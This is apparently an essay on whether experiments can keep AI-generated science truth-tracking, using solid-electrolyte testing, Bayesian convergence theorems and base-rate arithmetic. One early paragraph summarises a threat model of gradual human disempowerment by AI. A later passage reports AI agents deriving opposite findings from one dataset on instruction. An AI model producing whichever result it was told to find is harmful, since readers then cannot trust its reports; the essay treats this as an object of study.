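# Experimental feedback as a check on AI-produced science

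## The argument and its premises

Experimental feedback is what researchers learn about a claim by testing it against the world. A long tradition in the philosophy of science holds that this feedback keeps scientific beliefs close to the facts, whoever proposed them. This now matters in practice because AI systems propose hypotheses, plan experiments and, in some laboratories, direct the machines that perform them. If experiments correct a mistaken AI system as reliably as they correct a mistaken chemist, AI systems could take over much of science and still arrive at the truth. Whether experiments are that reliable depends on several assumptions, each of which can fail while the others hold. Some are close to common sense, but others fail regularly even when every researcher is human.

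### Why science looks like an exception

Much of the current interest in the argument comes from a worry about culture. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued that people could gradually lose their influence over the economy, the state and culture without any AI system seizing power. On their account, songs, slogans and religions have until now depended on people to spread them. People had to find them worth remembering and repeating, and had to survive doing so. This dependence kept culture roughly aligned with human welfare, though harmful ideas spread too. AI systems that write, select and pass on ideas could remove the dependence, and ideas could then thrive without benefiting anyone.

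Critics dispute how far such a drift could go. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that the account includes only feedback that makes matters worse and neglects the people who would notice, organise and resist. He points to the Luddites, who broke power looms in 1811–1812, and to recent strikes over the use of AI in creative industries. These social correctives work only if enough people object.

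Experiments seem to offer a different kind of corrective. A scientific claim also needs hosts, but popularity is not supposed to be enough, because the claim must also survive testing. A compound's electrical conductivity, for example, does not change when machines replace humans as the hosts of claims about it.

### The parts of a test

A solid electrolyte is a solid that ions (electrically charged atoms) can move through. Battery researchers want one that could replace the liquid in today's batteries. Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) use the search for such materials as their running example in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*. The basic measurement in that search is simple enough to show every part of a test.

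Suppose an AI system proposes that a new compound conducts lithium ions well, with a conductivity of at least 0.001 siemens per centimetre at room temperature. That proposal is a hypothesis: a claim about the world that could be false and that someone puts up for testing. A chemist presses the powder into a pellet, attaches an electrode to each face and measures the electrical resistance. The conductivity σ follows from the resistance R, the thickness L of the pellet and the area A of the electrodes:

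σ = L / (R × A)

A pellet 0.1 centimetres thick, with electrodes of one square centimetre, should have a resistance of 100 ohms or less. This is the prediction, a statement of what a particular measurement will show if the hypothesis is true. The experiment is the intervention the chemist sets up to test it.

The calculation that gives 100 ohms assumes, in addition to the hypothesis, that the pellet consists of the intended compound, that the electrodes touch the whole of each face, and that ions carry the current. Philosophers call these background claims auxiliary assumptions, and errors in them can change the result of the test. If the electrodes touch only half of each face, the resistance roughly doubles and a good conductor may fail. If electrons leak through the pellet, the resistance drops and a poor ion conductor may pass. Both kinds of error occur in real laboratories. Bisht and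 colleagues note that some conductivity measurements reflect the geometry of the sample more than the material, and that the usual readout combines resistance from the bulk of the material, the boundaries between crystal grains and the electrode contacts. Separating these takes expertise that chemists rarely write down.

Researchers are truth-tracking when evidence that depends on whether a claim is true leads them to accept true claims and drop false ones. A laboratory that declared every new compound a good conductor would identify all the good conductors, but it would never drop a false claim. A laboratory that guessed correctly by luck would not be tracking the truth, because it would have made the same guess about an insulator.

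An AI scientist is an AI system that carries out several steps of research, such as proposing hypotheses, planning experiments and interpreting results. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, uses the term more strictly, only for systems that combine all these steps and then revise their hypotheses. His example is Adam, a robot scientist from the 2000s that studied yeast genetics. Adam's software represented competing hypotheses in logical form, chose experiments to distinguish between them, ran the experiments with laboratory robots and then adjusted the probability of each hypothesis.

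In a closed-loop laboratory, software uses the results of each experiment to choose the next one, and machines carry it out. King calls this a self-driving laboratory and traces the design to Adam's successor, Eve, which screened compounds for early drug discovery. Such a laboratory can search for the best recipe within fixed limits without a hypothesis about why a recipe works.

### Six premises

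The argument has no standard formulation. Writers on AI scientists assert parts of it, usually in a sentence or two. The six premises below are a reconstruction of what its conclusion requires.

1. Source neutrality: the support for a hypothesis depends on how it fares in tests, whoever or whatever proposed it.
2. The verdict comes from nature: the outcome of an experiment depends on how the world is, and not on what the proposer hopes or expects.
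3. Results separate true hypotheses from false rivals.
4. Researchers, human or artificial, read the results correctly.
5. They revise their beliefs accordingly.
6. Someone runs the experiments that would expose errors.

Therefore science stays truth-tracking, whoever or whatever proposes the hypotheses.

The argument applies widely because of source neutrality, a principle close to views held by Charles Peirce, Robert Merton and Richard Feynman. Some researchers already apply it to AI scientists. *When AI Does Science* (2025), an audit of the AI scientist Kosmos in radiation biology, treats three of Kosmos's claims as preliminary hypotheses that must each be open to refutation. The auditors judged the claims by quantitative tests, not by how fluently they were written up. For one claimed correlation, the tests included simulations of what chance alone would produce.

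King comes closest to stating premise 2 outright. "Nature is honest", he writes, meaning that the physical world does not try to deceive scientists, whether human or AI. He contrasts it with business, politics and warfare, where opponents try to mislead one another. A pellet's resistance, for example, does not depend on the beliefs of whoever measures it. The claim is modest, since King allows that observations are noisy and models incomplete. It also does not rule out researchers misreporting their results.

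Testing a scientific claim against nature usually requires a new measurement. Fa and Culjak (2026) argue in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments* that much of empirical science relies on experiments, controls and replications for verification, and that further analysis of old data cannot replace them. They gave two AI agents the same American health survey and told one to find that higher vitamin D goes with less depression and the other to find no link. Both succeeded using defensible choices about the sample, the weighting and the statistical adjustments.

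The first agent reported that depression scores fell by 0.045 points for every extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood, with a 95% interval from 0.023 to 0.068. The second found no association. These results conflict less than they seem to, because the second agent's interval, on the same scale, runs from a fall of 0.050 to a rise of 0.060 and so includes the first agent's estimate. Still, the agents drew opposite headline conclusions from the same dataset. A randomised trial would have tested both conclusions in a way that neither agent could alter by changing its analysis.

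Periodic Labs, a company building AI scientists and automated laboratories for them, announced itself with the claim that new knowledge arises when ideas prove consistent with reality (reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *AI Scientists in the Lab*, 2025). The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in the company, made the boldest version of the argument in a16z's *Investing in Periodic Labs*. It describes nature as the environment in which the AI learns, and says that when you predict a material's properties and then synthesise it, "you know definitively whether you were right." This moves straight from premise 2 to the conclusion. Experimenters would hesitate to say "definitively", because measurements of a sample can be uncertain.

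Premise 3 is that results separate true hypotheses from false rivals. A reading of 80 ohms favours the hypothesis about ions only if its rivals would probably have produced a different reading. A leak of electrons could also produce 80 ohms, in which case the chemist cannot distinguish the two from this reading, however careful the work. A further measurement might distinguish them, for instance one using electrodes that let electrons through and block ions. AI agents face the same problem. *Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) describes a case in which three agents computed a measure that encoded the wrong physics but passed validation on held-out data from one set of conditions. Passing under those conditions did not ensure success under others, and scientific claims usually reach beyond the conditions tested.

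Reading a result and acting on it are also separate steps. A chemist may blame the compound for resistance that comes from a poor electrode contact, which is a failure of premise 4. Or she may read the spectrum correctly but dismiss it as an outlier, which is a failure of premise 5. Bisht and colleagues think current AI scientists are prone to the second mistake and discard an unexpected conductivity value as noise when it may be a reason to doubt the assumed mechanism of ion transport.

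Premise 6 is the easiest to overlook, because an experiment that nobody runs leaves no trace. Fa and Culjak use the term "negative space" for the missing evidence behind many published claims, meaning the tests that would have refuted a claim but were never run or never published. Automation alone does not supply this evidence. Adam produced knowledge that no human had supplied, but *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that people had engineered its model of the organism, its assays, its search space and its hardware in advance. If the model had contained an error that no experiment within that search space could reveal, Adam would have kept working without detecting it.

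### How much source neutrality covers

Source neutrality is a thesis about who proposes a hypothesis. An AI scientist in King's sense also designs the experiment, interprets the outcome and revises the hypotheses, so a flaw in the system can affect whether premises 3 to 6 hold. Heidari and Mohseni (2026), in *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, contrast AI with earlier instruments, which automated single steps and left people to judge the results. AI can perform the whole cycle, including the checking and criticism through which people would otherwise catch its errors.

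The argument is therefore strongest when an AI system supplies ideas and somebody independent tests them. It weakens as one system takes over more of the cycle, even though nature still determines the experimental results. Even King, who is optimistic, lists automated error among the dangers of AI scientists.

Some writers object to the whole view of science as a series of experimental results. Cosmos Institute's *AI and the Republic of Science* presents science as a social practice in which people choose which questions matter, what evidence counts and how much certainty is enough, and the community uses peer review, replication and debate to decide what it certifies as true. A defender of the six premises can accept much of this. Replication and debate help scientists interpret results correctly and run missing experiments, and it is an open question whether AI systems could do that work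 for one another.

Experiments can change how probable a claim is, but the decision to accept it also depends on the consequences of an error and who would bear them. A manufacturer about to build a factory around a new electrolyte would want far more measurements than a student choosing a thesis topic, and the measurements alone can't determine when either of them has enough.

### The seventh premise

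Suppose that all six premises hold. Kulveit and colleagues were concerned with human welfare, and the argument so far delivers only truth. A closed-loop laboratory could establish, correctly, the conductivity of ten thousand compounds that no factory could make, while the problem that was actually holding back better batteries went unstudied. The step from "truth-tracking" to "serves human interests" needs a further premise:

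7. The truths that science looks for, and the uses that people or AI systems make of them, serve human interests.

Experiments cannot establish which research questions matter. Bisht and colleagues observe that people choose to optimise a solid electrolyte for conductivity rather than for stability where it meets the electrodes, ease of manufacture or recyclability, and the AI system inherits that choice. Heidari and Mohseni assume that AI does the central work of research with fewer errors, less bias and less effort than people do. Following the philosopher Philip Kitcher, they still hold that human interests, not the facts, determine which findings are significant. An AI system could be as competent as they assume and still pursue ends that nobody shares, so they want accountable people to keep judging which questions matter.

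It is unclear whether anyone could write that judgement down for a machine to apply. Krenn and Champion (2026), in *Philosophy of Autonomous Science*, count interest among the main forces that steer research. In one of Krenn's projects, more than a hundred research group leaders helped rate how interesting they found over four thousand AI-generated ideas, but Krenn and Champion say they still cannot explain what makes an idea interesting. *Automating Pursuitworthiness* (2026) distinguishes whether systems that recommend research directions can set the agenda of science from whether they should.

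The choice of questions is also relevant to premise 6, because it determines which errors an experiment can expose. An AI scientist that measured only conductivity could report every value correctly and never discover that its best compound decomposes in contact with lithium metal.

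## Why the proposer should not matter

Philosophers, sociologists and physicists defended the first premise, source neutrality, long before AI scientists existed, often against people who wanted to reject theories because of who had proposed them. Their case is largely right, but stating it exactly in terms of probability theory gives a narrower principle than the slogans suggest.

### From Peirce to Feynman

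The American philosopher Charles Peirce gave the classic statement of this idea in *How to Make Our Ideas Clear* (1878). He imagined several people measuring the speed of light by unrelated methods, one from the transits of Venus, another from the eclipses of Jupiter's moons, and others with apparatus on Earth. Their first results may differ, but the results converge as each person improves his method. Peirce wrote that inquiry carries people with opposed views "by a force outside of themselves to one and the same conclusion".

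Peirce extended this beyond human beings. He thought that if humanity died out and another race arose with the ability and inclination to investigate, it would eventually have to reach the same true opinion. But he called convergence a hope and set no date for it. He acknowledged that human perversity could postpone agreement indefinitely, or even make everyone accept an arbitrary belief for as long as the human race lasted. He also defined truth as the opinion that all investigators would finally reach, so convergence is partly true by definition. A reader who rejects the definition can still accept his explanation that the methods in the example agree because they all respond to the same light.

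Merton (1942), in *The Normative Structure of Science*, turned the idea into a rule of conduct that he called universalism. Scientists should judge truth claims, "whatever their source", by impersonal criteria fixed in advance, namely agreement with observation and established knowledge. The claimant's race, nationality, religion and class are irrelevant. Merton, a sociologist writing during the Second World War, remarked that no Nuremberg decree could invalidate the Haber process, the German-Jewish chemist Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia.

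Scientists often break the rule. Merton recounts that during the First World War, researchers on both sides accused enemy colleagues of nationalistic bias, dishonesty and incompetence. He points out that nationalistic bias counts as an accusation only among people who think science should be free of it. Hillmert's more recent *The “Normative Structure” of Social Science* argues that Merton's principles have gained recognition but that scholars still do not fully follow them. These failures concern how people treat evidence. A chemist who ignores a foreign rival's data misjudges the support for the rival's theory but does not change it.

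The logical empiricists, philosophers who wanted to explain why science deserves its authority, needed this distinction to answer Nazi ideologues. The ideologues claimed that Jews and "Aryans" think in fundamentally different ways, so German students should not have to learn Einstein's physics. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theory and Observation in Science* (2009), the logical empiricists replied that cultural and ethnic factors have no bearing on what anyone can validly infer about a theory from observation reports.

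Hans Reichenbach supplied the standard vocabulary in *Experience and Prediction* (1938). The context of discovery covers how somebody arrives at an idea, and the context of justification covers the reasons for accepting it. Karl Popper had drawn a similar line in 1934, leaving the origin of ideas to psychology and limiting the logic of science to testing them. August Kekulé said that the ring structure of benzene came to him as he dozed and pictured a snake seizing its own tail. That dream belongs to the context of discovery, while chemists accepted the ring because it explained the number of different compounds that form when other atoms replace benzene's hydrogens. By the same reasoning, a language model's route to a hypothesis about lithium transport may be obscure without counting against the hypothesis.

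In a 1964 lecture at Cornell, the physicist Richard Feynman said that physicists guess a law, compute its consequences and compare them with experiment, and that a guess that disagrees with experiment is wrong, however beautiful it is and whoever made it. Bisht and colleagues open their paper with part of this passage, although they doubt that current AI scientists can do without people. The two views are consistent, because Feynman's remark concerns only what happens to a guess after somebody has tested it properly. It explains how a guess fails, but not how confident we should be in a guess that passes, which we need probabilities to express.

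### How much a result should change a belief

Suppose somebody proposes hypothesis H, that a coating protects a solid electrolyte from moist air. Without protection, 40% of pellets survive a week on the shelf. If H is true, 80% of coated pellets will survive, and if H is false, coated pellets will do no better than bare ones. A laboratory coats 20 pellets, and 16 survive.

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the effect of such a result on the odds of H, meaning the probability that H is true divided by the probability that it is false:

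odds after the result = likelihood ratio × odds before the result

In symbols, with E for the result:

P(H | E) / P(not-H | E) = [P(E | H) / P(E | not-H)] × [P(H) / P(not-H)]

P(E | H) means the probability of E if H is true. The last fraction comes from the prior, the probability given to H before the result is known. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the result is if H is true than if it is false. James Hawthorne, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, emphasises that the likelihood ratios carry the full import of the evidence, so a result can affect the comparison between two hypotheses only through them.

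Each surviving pellet has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.4 = 2, and each failed pellet has a ratio of 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3. When results are independent of one another, given the hypothesis, their ratios multiply:

2¹⁶ × (1/3)⁴ = 65,536 / 81 ≈ 809

A chemist who began with a prior of 0.5, or odds of 1 to 1, now has odds of 809 to 1, a probability of 0.999. A colleague who began at 0.01, or odds of 1 to 99, now has odds of about 8.2 to 1, a probability of 0.89. Perhaps the chemist trusted the idea because a respected friend proposed it, and her colleague distrusted it because it came from a language model. The factor of 809 is the same for both because it depends only on how often coated and bare pellets survive, not on who proposed the idea.

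The rule also lowers confidence in false hypotheses, regardless of who proposed them. If the coating did nothing, a typical batch would have 8 survivors and 12 failures, giving a likelihood ratio of about 2,076 to 1 against the coating. Someone who had been 99% sure that the coating worked would then be less than 5% sure.

A test in physics has the same structure. In 1919, months after the First World War ended, British astronomers tested general relativity, a theory by Albert Einstein, who worked in Berlin. The theory implied that the Sun would deflect starlight passing near its edge by 1.75 arcseconds (an arcsecond is 1/3600 of a degree). Newton's theory implied half as much, 0.875, if light has weight. Hawthorne reports that Arthur Eddington's group measured 1.61 arcseconds, with an error of 0.31, and Andrew Crommelin's group measured 1.98, with an error of 0.12.

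If measurement errors follow a bell curve, Eddington's figure is about 15 times more probable under Einstein's theory than under Newton's. Crommelin's figure gives an eighteen-digit ratio, which isn't reliable as an exact number because it assumes that the bell curve still holds nine standard deviations from the centre, where no one had checked it. But both results favour Einstein, and even an English astronomer who disliked Germans would have had to apply the same ratios.

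### Why different starting points converge

The two chemists in the example still differ, at 0.999 and 0.89. Testing more pellets would bring them closer. A sceptic who gave the coating one chance in a million would reach 99% if 44 of 55 pellets survived, the same survival rate as before.

Logarithms explain the pattern because they turn multiplication into addition. Each survivor adds 0.69 to the natural logarithm of the likelihood ratio, and each failure subtracts 1.10. If the coating works, 80% of pellets survive, and the average change per pellet is 0.8 × 0.69 − 0.2 × 1.10, or about +0.33. If it does not work, the average change is about −0.38. Chance makes the total fluctuate, but over many pellets the average change outweighs the fluctuations, and the ratio grows without limit or shrinks toward zero. The prior contributes only a fixed amount at the start, so its effect eventually becomes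 negligible. In general, when H is true, the average change is positive unless H and its rival give every possible outcome the same probability.

Peirce himself championed this long-run standard for inductive inference. *Convergence to the Truth* (2024) traces to him the view that convergence should play a significant role in evaluating methods of inference, and follows its development through Reichenbach and the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Statisticians later proved several convergence theorems. Leonard Savage showed in 1954 that someone who starts with a finite list of hypotheses and a non-zero prior for the true one, then repeats an informative observation, will almost certainly become nearly sure of the truth.

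In 1962 David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved that two observers with different priors will come to agree about the future if they see the same endless stream of data and neither rules out anything the other considers possible. The largest gap between their probabilities, across all future events, shrinks towards zero as the data accumulate. Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, describes such observers as rational and "not too opinionated".

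QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* includes a simulation that shows how quickly opinions can converge. A sceptic expects a coin to land heads about 11% of the time, an optimist expects 89%, and the actual figure is 65%. After 600 flips, their forecasts for the next flip differ by only about one percentage point. The largest gap between the probabilities they assign to any future event has fallen from 0.99 to 0.23. That gap is still considerable because these events include precise questions about the long run, such as whether the final share of heads will exceed 64%.

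The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because the probability of one that each observer assigns to their eventual merging is calculated from that observer's own prior. Blackwell and Dubins's theorem does not cover a coin whose bias is exactly 65%, because both observers spread their priors over every possible bias and so gave that exact value a probability of zero. Convergence in the simulation follows from a different theorem. Merging is also only a form of agreement, so two observers who both exclude the truth at the start can agree perfectly and be wrong.

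Hawthorne's own result, in the 2018 revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, is closer to what source neutrality needs. His Likelihood Ratio Convergence Theorem uses no priors. If one hypothesis is true and a rival differs from it about the probabilities of some experimental outcomes, then a long enough series of such experiments will very probably drive the likelihood ratio of the rival to the true hypothesis towards zero. The theorem also sets a minimum for how fast this is likely to happen. The speed depends on how sharply the experiments discriminate between the hypotheses. If the coating raised survival only from 40% to 45%, it would take about 1,300 pellets, on average, to reach the factor of 809 that 20 pellets gave in the earlier example.

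### What the theorems require

The true hypothesis must start with a prior above zero. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior odds by the likelihood ratio, so no experiment can raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero. Software that searches a fixed list of hypotheses effectively gives a prior of zero to everything outside the list. People do the same to theories that nobody has thought of yet, and Hawthorne accepts that such a theory might fit the existing evidence better than any on the list.

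People must also agree on the likelihoods. Suppose a critic notices that the laboratory's air was unusually dry and thinks that 80% of bare pellets would have survived there too. For this critic, every result has a likelihood ratio of one, so the 16 survivors are no evidence for the coating. Testing more pellets in the same dry room would not change this. Such disagreements come from different background assumptions, and settling them can take specialist knowledge. The factor of 809 therefore applies only for people who already share a view of the experiment.

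Even when people agree on the likelihoods, the theorems depend on premise 3, that results distinguish the hypothesis from its rivals. If two theories about the coating both predict 80% survival, counting survivors will never distinguish between them, although both will become more probable relative to the hypothesis that the coating does nothing.

Multiplying the ratios also requires the results to be independent. If all 20 pellets came from one batch that happened to be unusually stable, they are closer to one result than to 20. One surviving pellet has a ratio of 2, which would raise the sceptical colleague's probability from 0.01 to just under 0.02. Independence matters for automated laboratories, where one machine can repeat a measurement thousands of times with the same undetected fault.

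None of these conditions depends on who proposes the hypothesis. An AI scientist that gave the true hypothesis a fair prior, used sound likelihoods and ran experiments that could distinguish between hypotheses would approach the truth just as a human would. But the theorems assume that experiments continue for as long as necessary. Scientists usually accept or reject a claim after a few tests, sometimes after one, and with so few tests the number of proposals matters.

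### The objection from volume

A test that passes 80% of true hypotheses and 5% of false ones has a power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%. If researchers put forward 1,000 hypotheses, of which 10% are true, the test passes 80 of the 100 true ones and 45 of the 900 false ones. Of the 125 accepted claims, 64% are true.

If an AI system now generates 100,000 hypotheses, of which 1% are true, the same test passes 800 of the 1,000 true ones and 4,950 of the 99,000 false ones. Only about 14% of the accepted claims are true, even though the test is as good as before. John Ioannidis made this kind of calculation famous in 2005, when he used it to argue that most published research findings are false. At that time, people still wrote nearly all the hypotheses.

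Passing the test has a likelihood ratio of 0.8 / 0.05 = 16, whichever group a hypothesis belongs to. The share of accepted claims that are true falls because the base rate, the proportion of tested hypotheses that are true, falls from 10% to 1%. The base rate is the appropriate prior for a hypothesis picked at random from the group. Testing more hypotheses does not by itself lower the share. If 10% of the 100,000 had been true, 64% of the accepted claims would still have been true, though 4,500 false claims would also have been accepted. The objection therefore holds only if hypotheses that take little effort to produce are, on average, less likely to be true.

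That assumption is plausible but not certain. When each experiment takes months, chemists discard most of their ideas before testing them, and a system that can produce ideas very easily has less reason to do so. But a well-trained system might guess better than a chemist. The 10% and 1% figures are illustrations, and the true base rate will vary by field and by AI system.

A large set of AI-generated hypotheses may also contain fewer distinct ideas than hypotheses. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 leading models from four companies published papers in materials science and biology and asked for new hypotheses extending the work. For the materials papers, ten hypotheses from a single model amounted to about 2.9 distinct ideas by a standard measure of diversity, and ten from ten different models amounted to only 3.6.

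The natural remedy is to retest the hypotheses that pass. In the group of 100,000, 5,750 hypotheses pass the first test. If a second, independent test has the same power and error rate, 640 true hypotheses and about 248 false ones pass it, which raises the share of true claims from 14% to 72%. The table gives the share of true claims among hypotheses that have passed every test so far.

| Base rate | After one test | After two tests | After three tests |
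|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
| 1% | 14% | 72% | 98% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 20% | 80% |

This is convergence again, since each passed test multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16 and the gap between good and bad sources of hypotheses closes. But repeated testing also rejects more true hypotheses. The first two tests together reject 360 of the 1,000. A stricter first test would also help. If only 0.5% of false hypotheses passed it and the power stayed at 80%, then 62% of the accepted claims in the large group would be true after one test. Keeping the power that high would usually take more measurements per hypothesis.

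Either way, somebody has to run the extra experiments, and laboratories have limited capacity. In some fields, proposals already far outnumber tests. Bisht and colleagues cite GNoME, a Google DeepMind system that predicted 2.2 million crystal structures. When its results were published, researchers had independently made 736 of those structures, or about 0.03%. Nobody had tried to make most of the others, so this figure is not a success rate, but for nearly all of the predictions there was no successful synthesis to update on.

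Selective reporting makes the arithmetic worse, and Bisht and colleagues warn that automated loops of proposing and testing could amplify it by orders of magnitude. In the test with 20 pellets, a useless coating has about one chance in 3,150 of producing 16 or more survivors, so among 100,000 useless coatings roughly 32 would do so. A reader who sees one of these results without knowing about the other 99,999 attempts will probably start from too high a prior. Bisht and colleagues want AI scientists to register every hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or automated experiment begins. This would let readers estimate the base rate.

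### How the proposer matters after all

The volume objection shows that "support for a hypothesis" can mean two things. It can mean the likelihood ratio, in which case source neutrality holds, because a pass multiplies the odds by 16 whoever proposed the hypothesis. It can also mean how confident a reader should be after the result, and then the proposer can matter. After one positive result, a reader should assign a probability of 64% to a hypothesis from a source that is right 10% of the time, but only 14% to one from a source that is right 1% of the time.

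A defender of Merton could answer that readers should judge the hypothesis itself. Merton's impersonal criteria include fit with established knowledge, and a chemist who understands a proposed mechanism has better evidence about it than its author's name. That is correct when someone has time to think about each proposal. Nobody has time to do that for 100,000 proposals, so the source's record may be the best information available. Judging a proposal by its source's measured record of success is different from judging it by nationality or a general dislike of machines. The record provides a prior that evidence can correct, and the prior has almost no effect after the hypothesis passes three tests.

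The origin of a hypothesis can also matter when its author had already seen the data. Hawthorne points out that for any body of evidence it is easy to invent hypotheses that entail all of it. Such hypotheses give the evidence a probability of one, so only a low prior can keep their posterior probability low. A language model can invent them far faster than a person can. The fair response is to ask for a new prediction and test it. A hypothesis that passes should get the usual credit, whatever its history.

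A proposer who also runs the test can affect the likelihood ratio. The ratio does not depend on the proposer only if the probability of the reported result is determined by the truth of the hypothesis and the set-up of the experiment. This is a reasonable assumption when an independent laboratory counts the surviving pellets. It fails for the two agents that Fa and Culjak sent into the same health survey with opposite instructions. If an agent would report a link between vitamin D and depression whether or not one existed, its report has a likelihood ratio of one and adds nothing to the survey data, which may still be informative.

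Source neutrality therefore means that the same result from the same independent test gives a hypothesis the same factor, whether it came from a human, a language model or a daydream. Later experiments can reverse the whole gain in each case. Source neutrality does not guarantee that a reader should be equally confident in all three hypotheses after one experiment, or that most accepted claims are true. It also does not cover an AI scientist that reports on its own hypotheses, because the reader must then also ask how often the system would have reported success if the hypothesis had been false.

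## What counts as an answer from nature

According to Premise 2, an experiment's outcome depends on how the world is. Many of the checks that AI-produced claims pass are not experiments, and some would give the same result whatever the world was like. A check can correct a mistaken claim about a compound only if the compound affects the result.

### From review to experiment

Take again the claim that a new compound conducts lithium ions well. Researchers could check it in five ways, listed here from least to most contact with the compound.

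1. Another AI model reviews the claim and the reasoning behind it.
2. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of questions with known answers, shows how well the AI system predicts the conductivity of compounds that chemists have already measured.
3. A simulation calculates how ions would move through the compound if certain equations described it correctly.
4. An experiment on a stand-in measures something similar but easier to obtain, such as a close chemical relative. In medicine the stand-in is often a cell line, a population of cells that laboratories can keep growing.
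5. An experiment on the target measures the compound itself.

A reviewing model can find an algebra mistake or a conflict with published data, but it is less useful against errors it shares with the model under review. Bisht and colleagues tested the diversity of AI-generated hypotheses with a similarity measure on which identical texts score 1. For the materials papers, answers from different companies' models had an average similarity of 0.64, compared with 0.72 for repeated answers from one model. The experiment compared proposals, not reviews, but models that propose the same ideas may well overlook the same faults. Many AI scientists include a critic agent, which can only choose among ideas the underlying model has already produced.

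Benchmarks have more contact with the world because somebody once measured the answers, but they can still mislead. Bisht and colleagues cite models that got top scores on a chest X-ray test without receiving any X-rays, probably by exploiting patterns in the wording of the questions. They also cite a survey of 294 papers, across 17 fields, whose training data contained leaked information about the answers. Correcting the leaks removed the apparent advantage of complex machine-learning models over older methods. Even a sound benchmark only measures how well the system answers old questions. Its performance on them supplies a prior for the new claim but doesn't test it.

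Scientists often study stand-ins. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* gives the example of Gregor Mendel, who bred pea plants to learn about heredity in general. Biologists study the worm *Caenorhabditis elegans* to learn how genes control development in other animals. The philosopher Isabelle Peschard separates the target of such an experiment, the worm, from its motivation, which may be an interest in all animals. This distinction helps in reading claims about AI discoveries in medicine. A real experiment may show that a drug works on cultured cells, but the claim that it works in patients needs its own evidence.

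Researchers often stop before they reach the target because experiments take much longer than simulations. According to Bisht and colleagues, a standard quantum-mechanical calculation of a crystal's energy takes hours, while an attempt to make the crystal can take months. It therefore matters a great deal how well a simulation can replace an experiment.

### Surprise and confoundment

Morgan (2005), in *Experiments versus models*, gives a reason to prefer experiments to models. She writes about economics, where a model is usually a set of equations and a laboratory experiment has real people making choices. Economists may be surprised by a model's result, but they can always trace it back to assumptions that somebody built into the model. An experiment can also confound them, by which Morgan means that it can produce a result existing theory cannot explain.

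One of Morgan's examples is preference reversal. Many people would rather play a bet with a high chance of a small prize than a bet with a low chance of a large one, yet they demand a higher price to sell the second bet. Standard theories of choice imply that the preferred bet should also have the higher price. When a pattern like this appears, Morgan writes, experimenters first treat it as an artefact of the set-up and try to remove it by changing the design. They accept it as real behaviour only after it has persisted through many replications and design changes.

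Morgan attributes the difference to materials. The experiment contains people making decisions, as the world outside does, whereas the model contains mathematics. She borrows from the philosopher Rom Harré, who described a laboratory colony of fruit flies as a domesticated version of a natural system. Harré thought that researchers could make strong inferences from laboratory flies to wild flies, or the reverse, because they are the same kind of thing. He was more cautious about apparatus that creates things that do not occur in the wild, such as the particles produced at CERN.

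Dan Shechtman's 1982 discovery is a clear case of confoundment, though Bisht and colleagues recount it for a different purpose. He observed a diffraction pattern with five-fold symmetry, which a theorem rules out for any crystal whose structure repeats at regular intervals. Other scientists were hostile for years. The pattern came from a new kind of order, in which the atoms follow a rule but their arrangement never exactly repeats. A simulation that builds every crystal by repeating one small block, as standard energy calculations do, could not have produced it.

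Even a physical experiment may leave no room for a result that confounds the experimenter. Morgan stresses that participants must be free to behave in ways the theory does not predict, because otherwise their behaviour can neither support the theory nor refute it. Automated laboratories face a similar requirement. Suppose a robot records only whether each pellet conducts better than 0.001 siemens per centimetre. Its measurements depend on the pellets, but a pellet with an entirely new property would get the same log entry as an ordinary one.

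### The case for simulation

Several philosophers reject Morgan's ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computer Simulations in Science* (2013, revised 2026), Emily Parke points out that simulations often surprise the people who run them, because nobody can foresee every consequence of a set of equations and researchers often run code that others wrote. She also thinks a researcher's state of mind is the wrong basis for distinguishing two methods. Adrian Currie defends Morgan. He argues that experiments are distinctive because they can surprise us by bringing theory into contact with the world. His argument seems right, since a simulation can reveal an unexpected consequence of its equations but not a force they leave out.

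Wendy Parker and Eric Winsberg raise a more difficult objection. They argue that how informative a study is depends on whether it resembles its target in the relevant respects and whether researchers have good grounds for thinking so, rather than on whether the two share a material. An engineer may simulate a silicon device on a computer with a silicon processor, but the shared silicon doesn't make the simulation any more trustworthy. A simulation of the solar system based on the best available mechanics will predict the planets' orbits better than any laboratory experiment could.

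The example is convincing, and it also shows that the simulation's authority comes from more than three centuries of astronomers comparing the laws of motion with the observed positions of planets. In *Evidence and Knowledge from Computer Simulation*, Parker (2022) describes simulation results as higher-order evidence, meaning evidence that other evidence about a hypothesis already exists. Someone who lacks that other evidence can learn something new about the world from the simulation. On this account, a good simulation applies what earlier observations established to a case that nobody has yet examined.

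A simulation can be as informative as an experiment when researchers have tested its equations in conditions like those of the new case. Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether the program solves its equations accurately, from validation, which checks whether the equations describe the target well enough for the purpose. Validation usually means comparing the output with observations, but researchers often run simulations because observations are scarce. Parker has complained that modellers often put output and data side by side without saying what the comparison shows. She wants them to ask whether the simulation would probably have given a different result if the hypothesis were false, which is the question behind a severe test.

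For new materials and new biology, the relevant conditions are often untested. Duraisamy (2025), in *Active Inference AI Systems for Scientific Discovery*, calls the distance between computation and the world the "reality gap" and warns that simulations add biases of their own. He bases the need for experiments partly on Kurt Gödel's proof that formal systems are incomplete, but the argument doesn't require it. Many possible laws of nature are mathematically consistent, and only observation can show which hold. Duraisamy makes the point more simply with the example of Michael Faraday, who discovered electromagnetic induction by experiment before the equations that describe it existed.

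### GNoME's 2.2 million crystals

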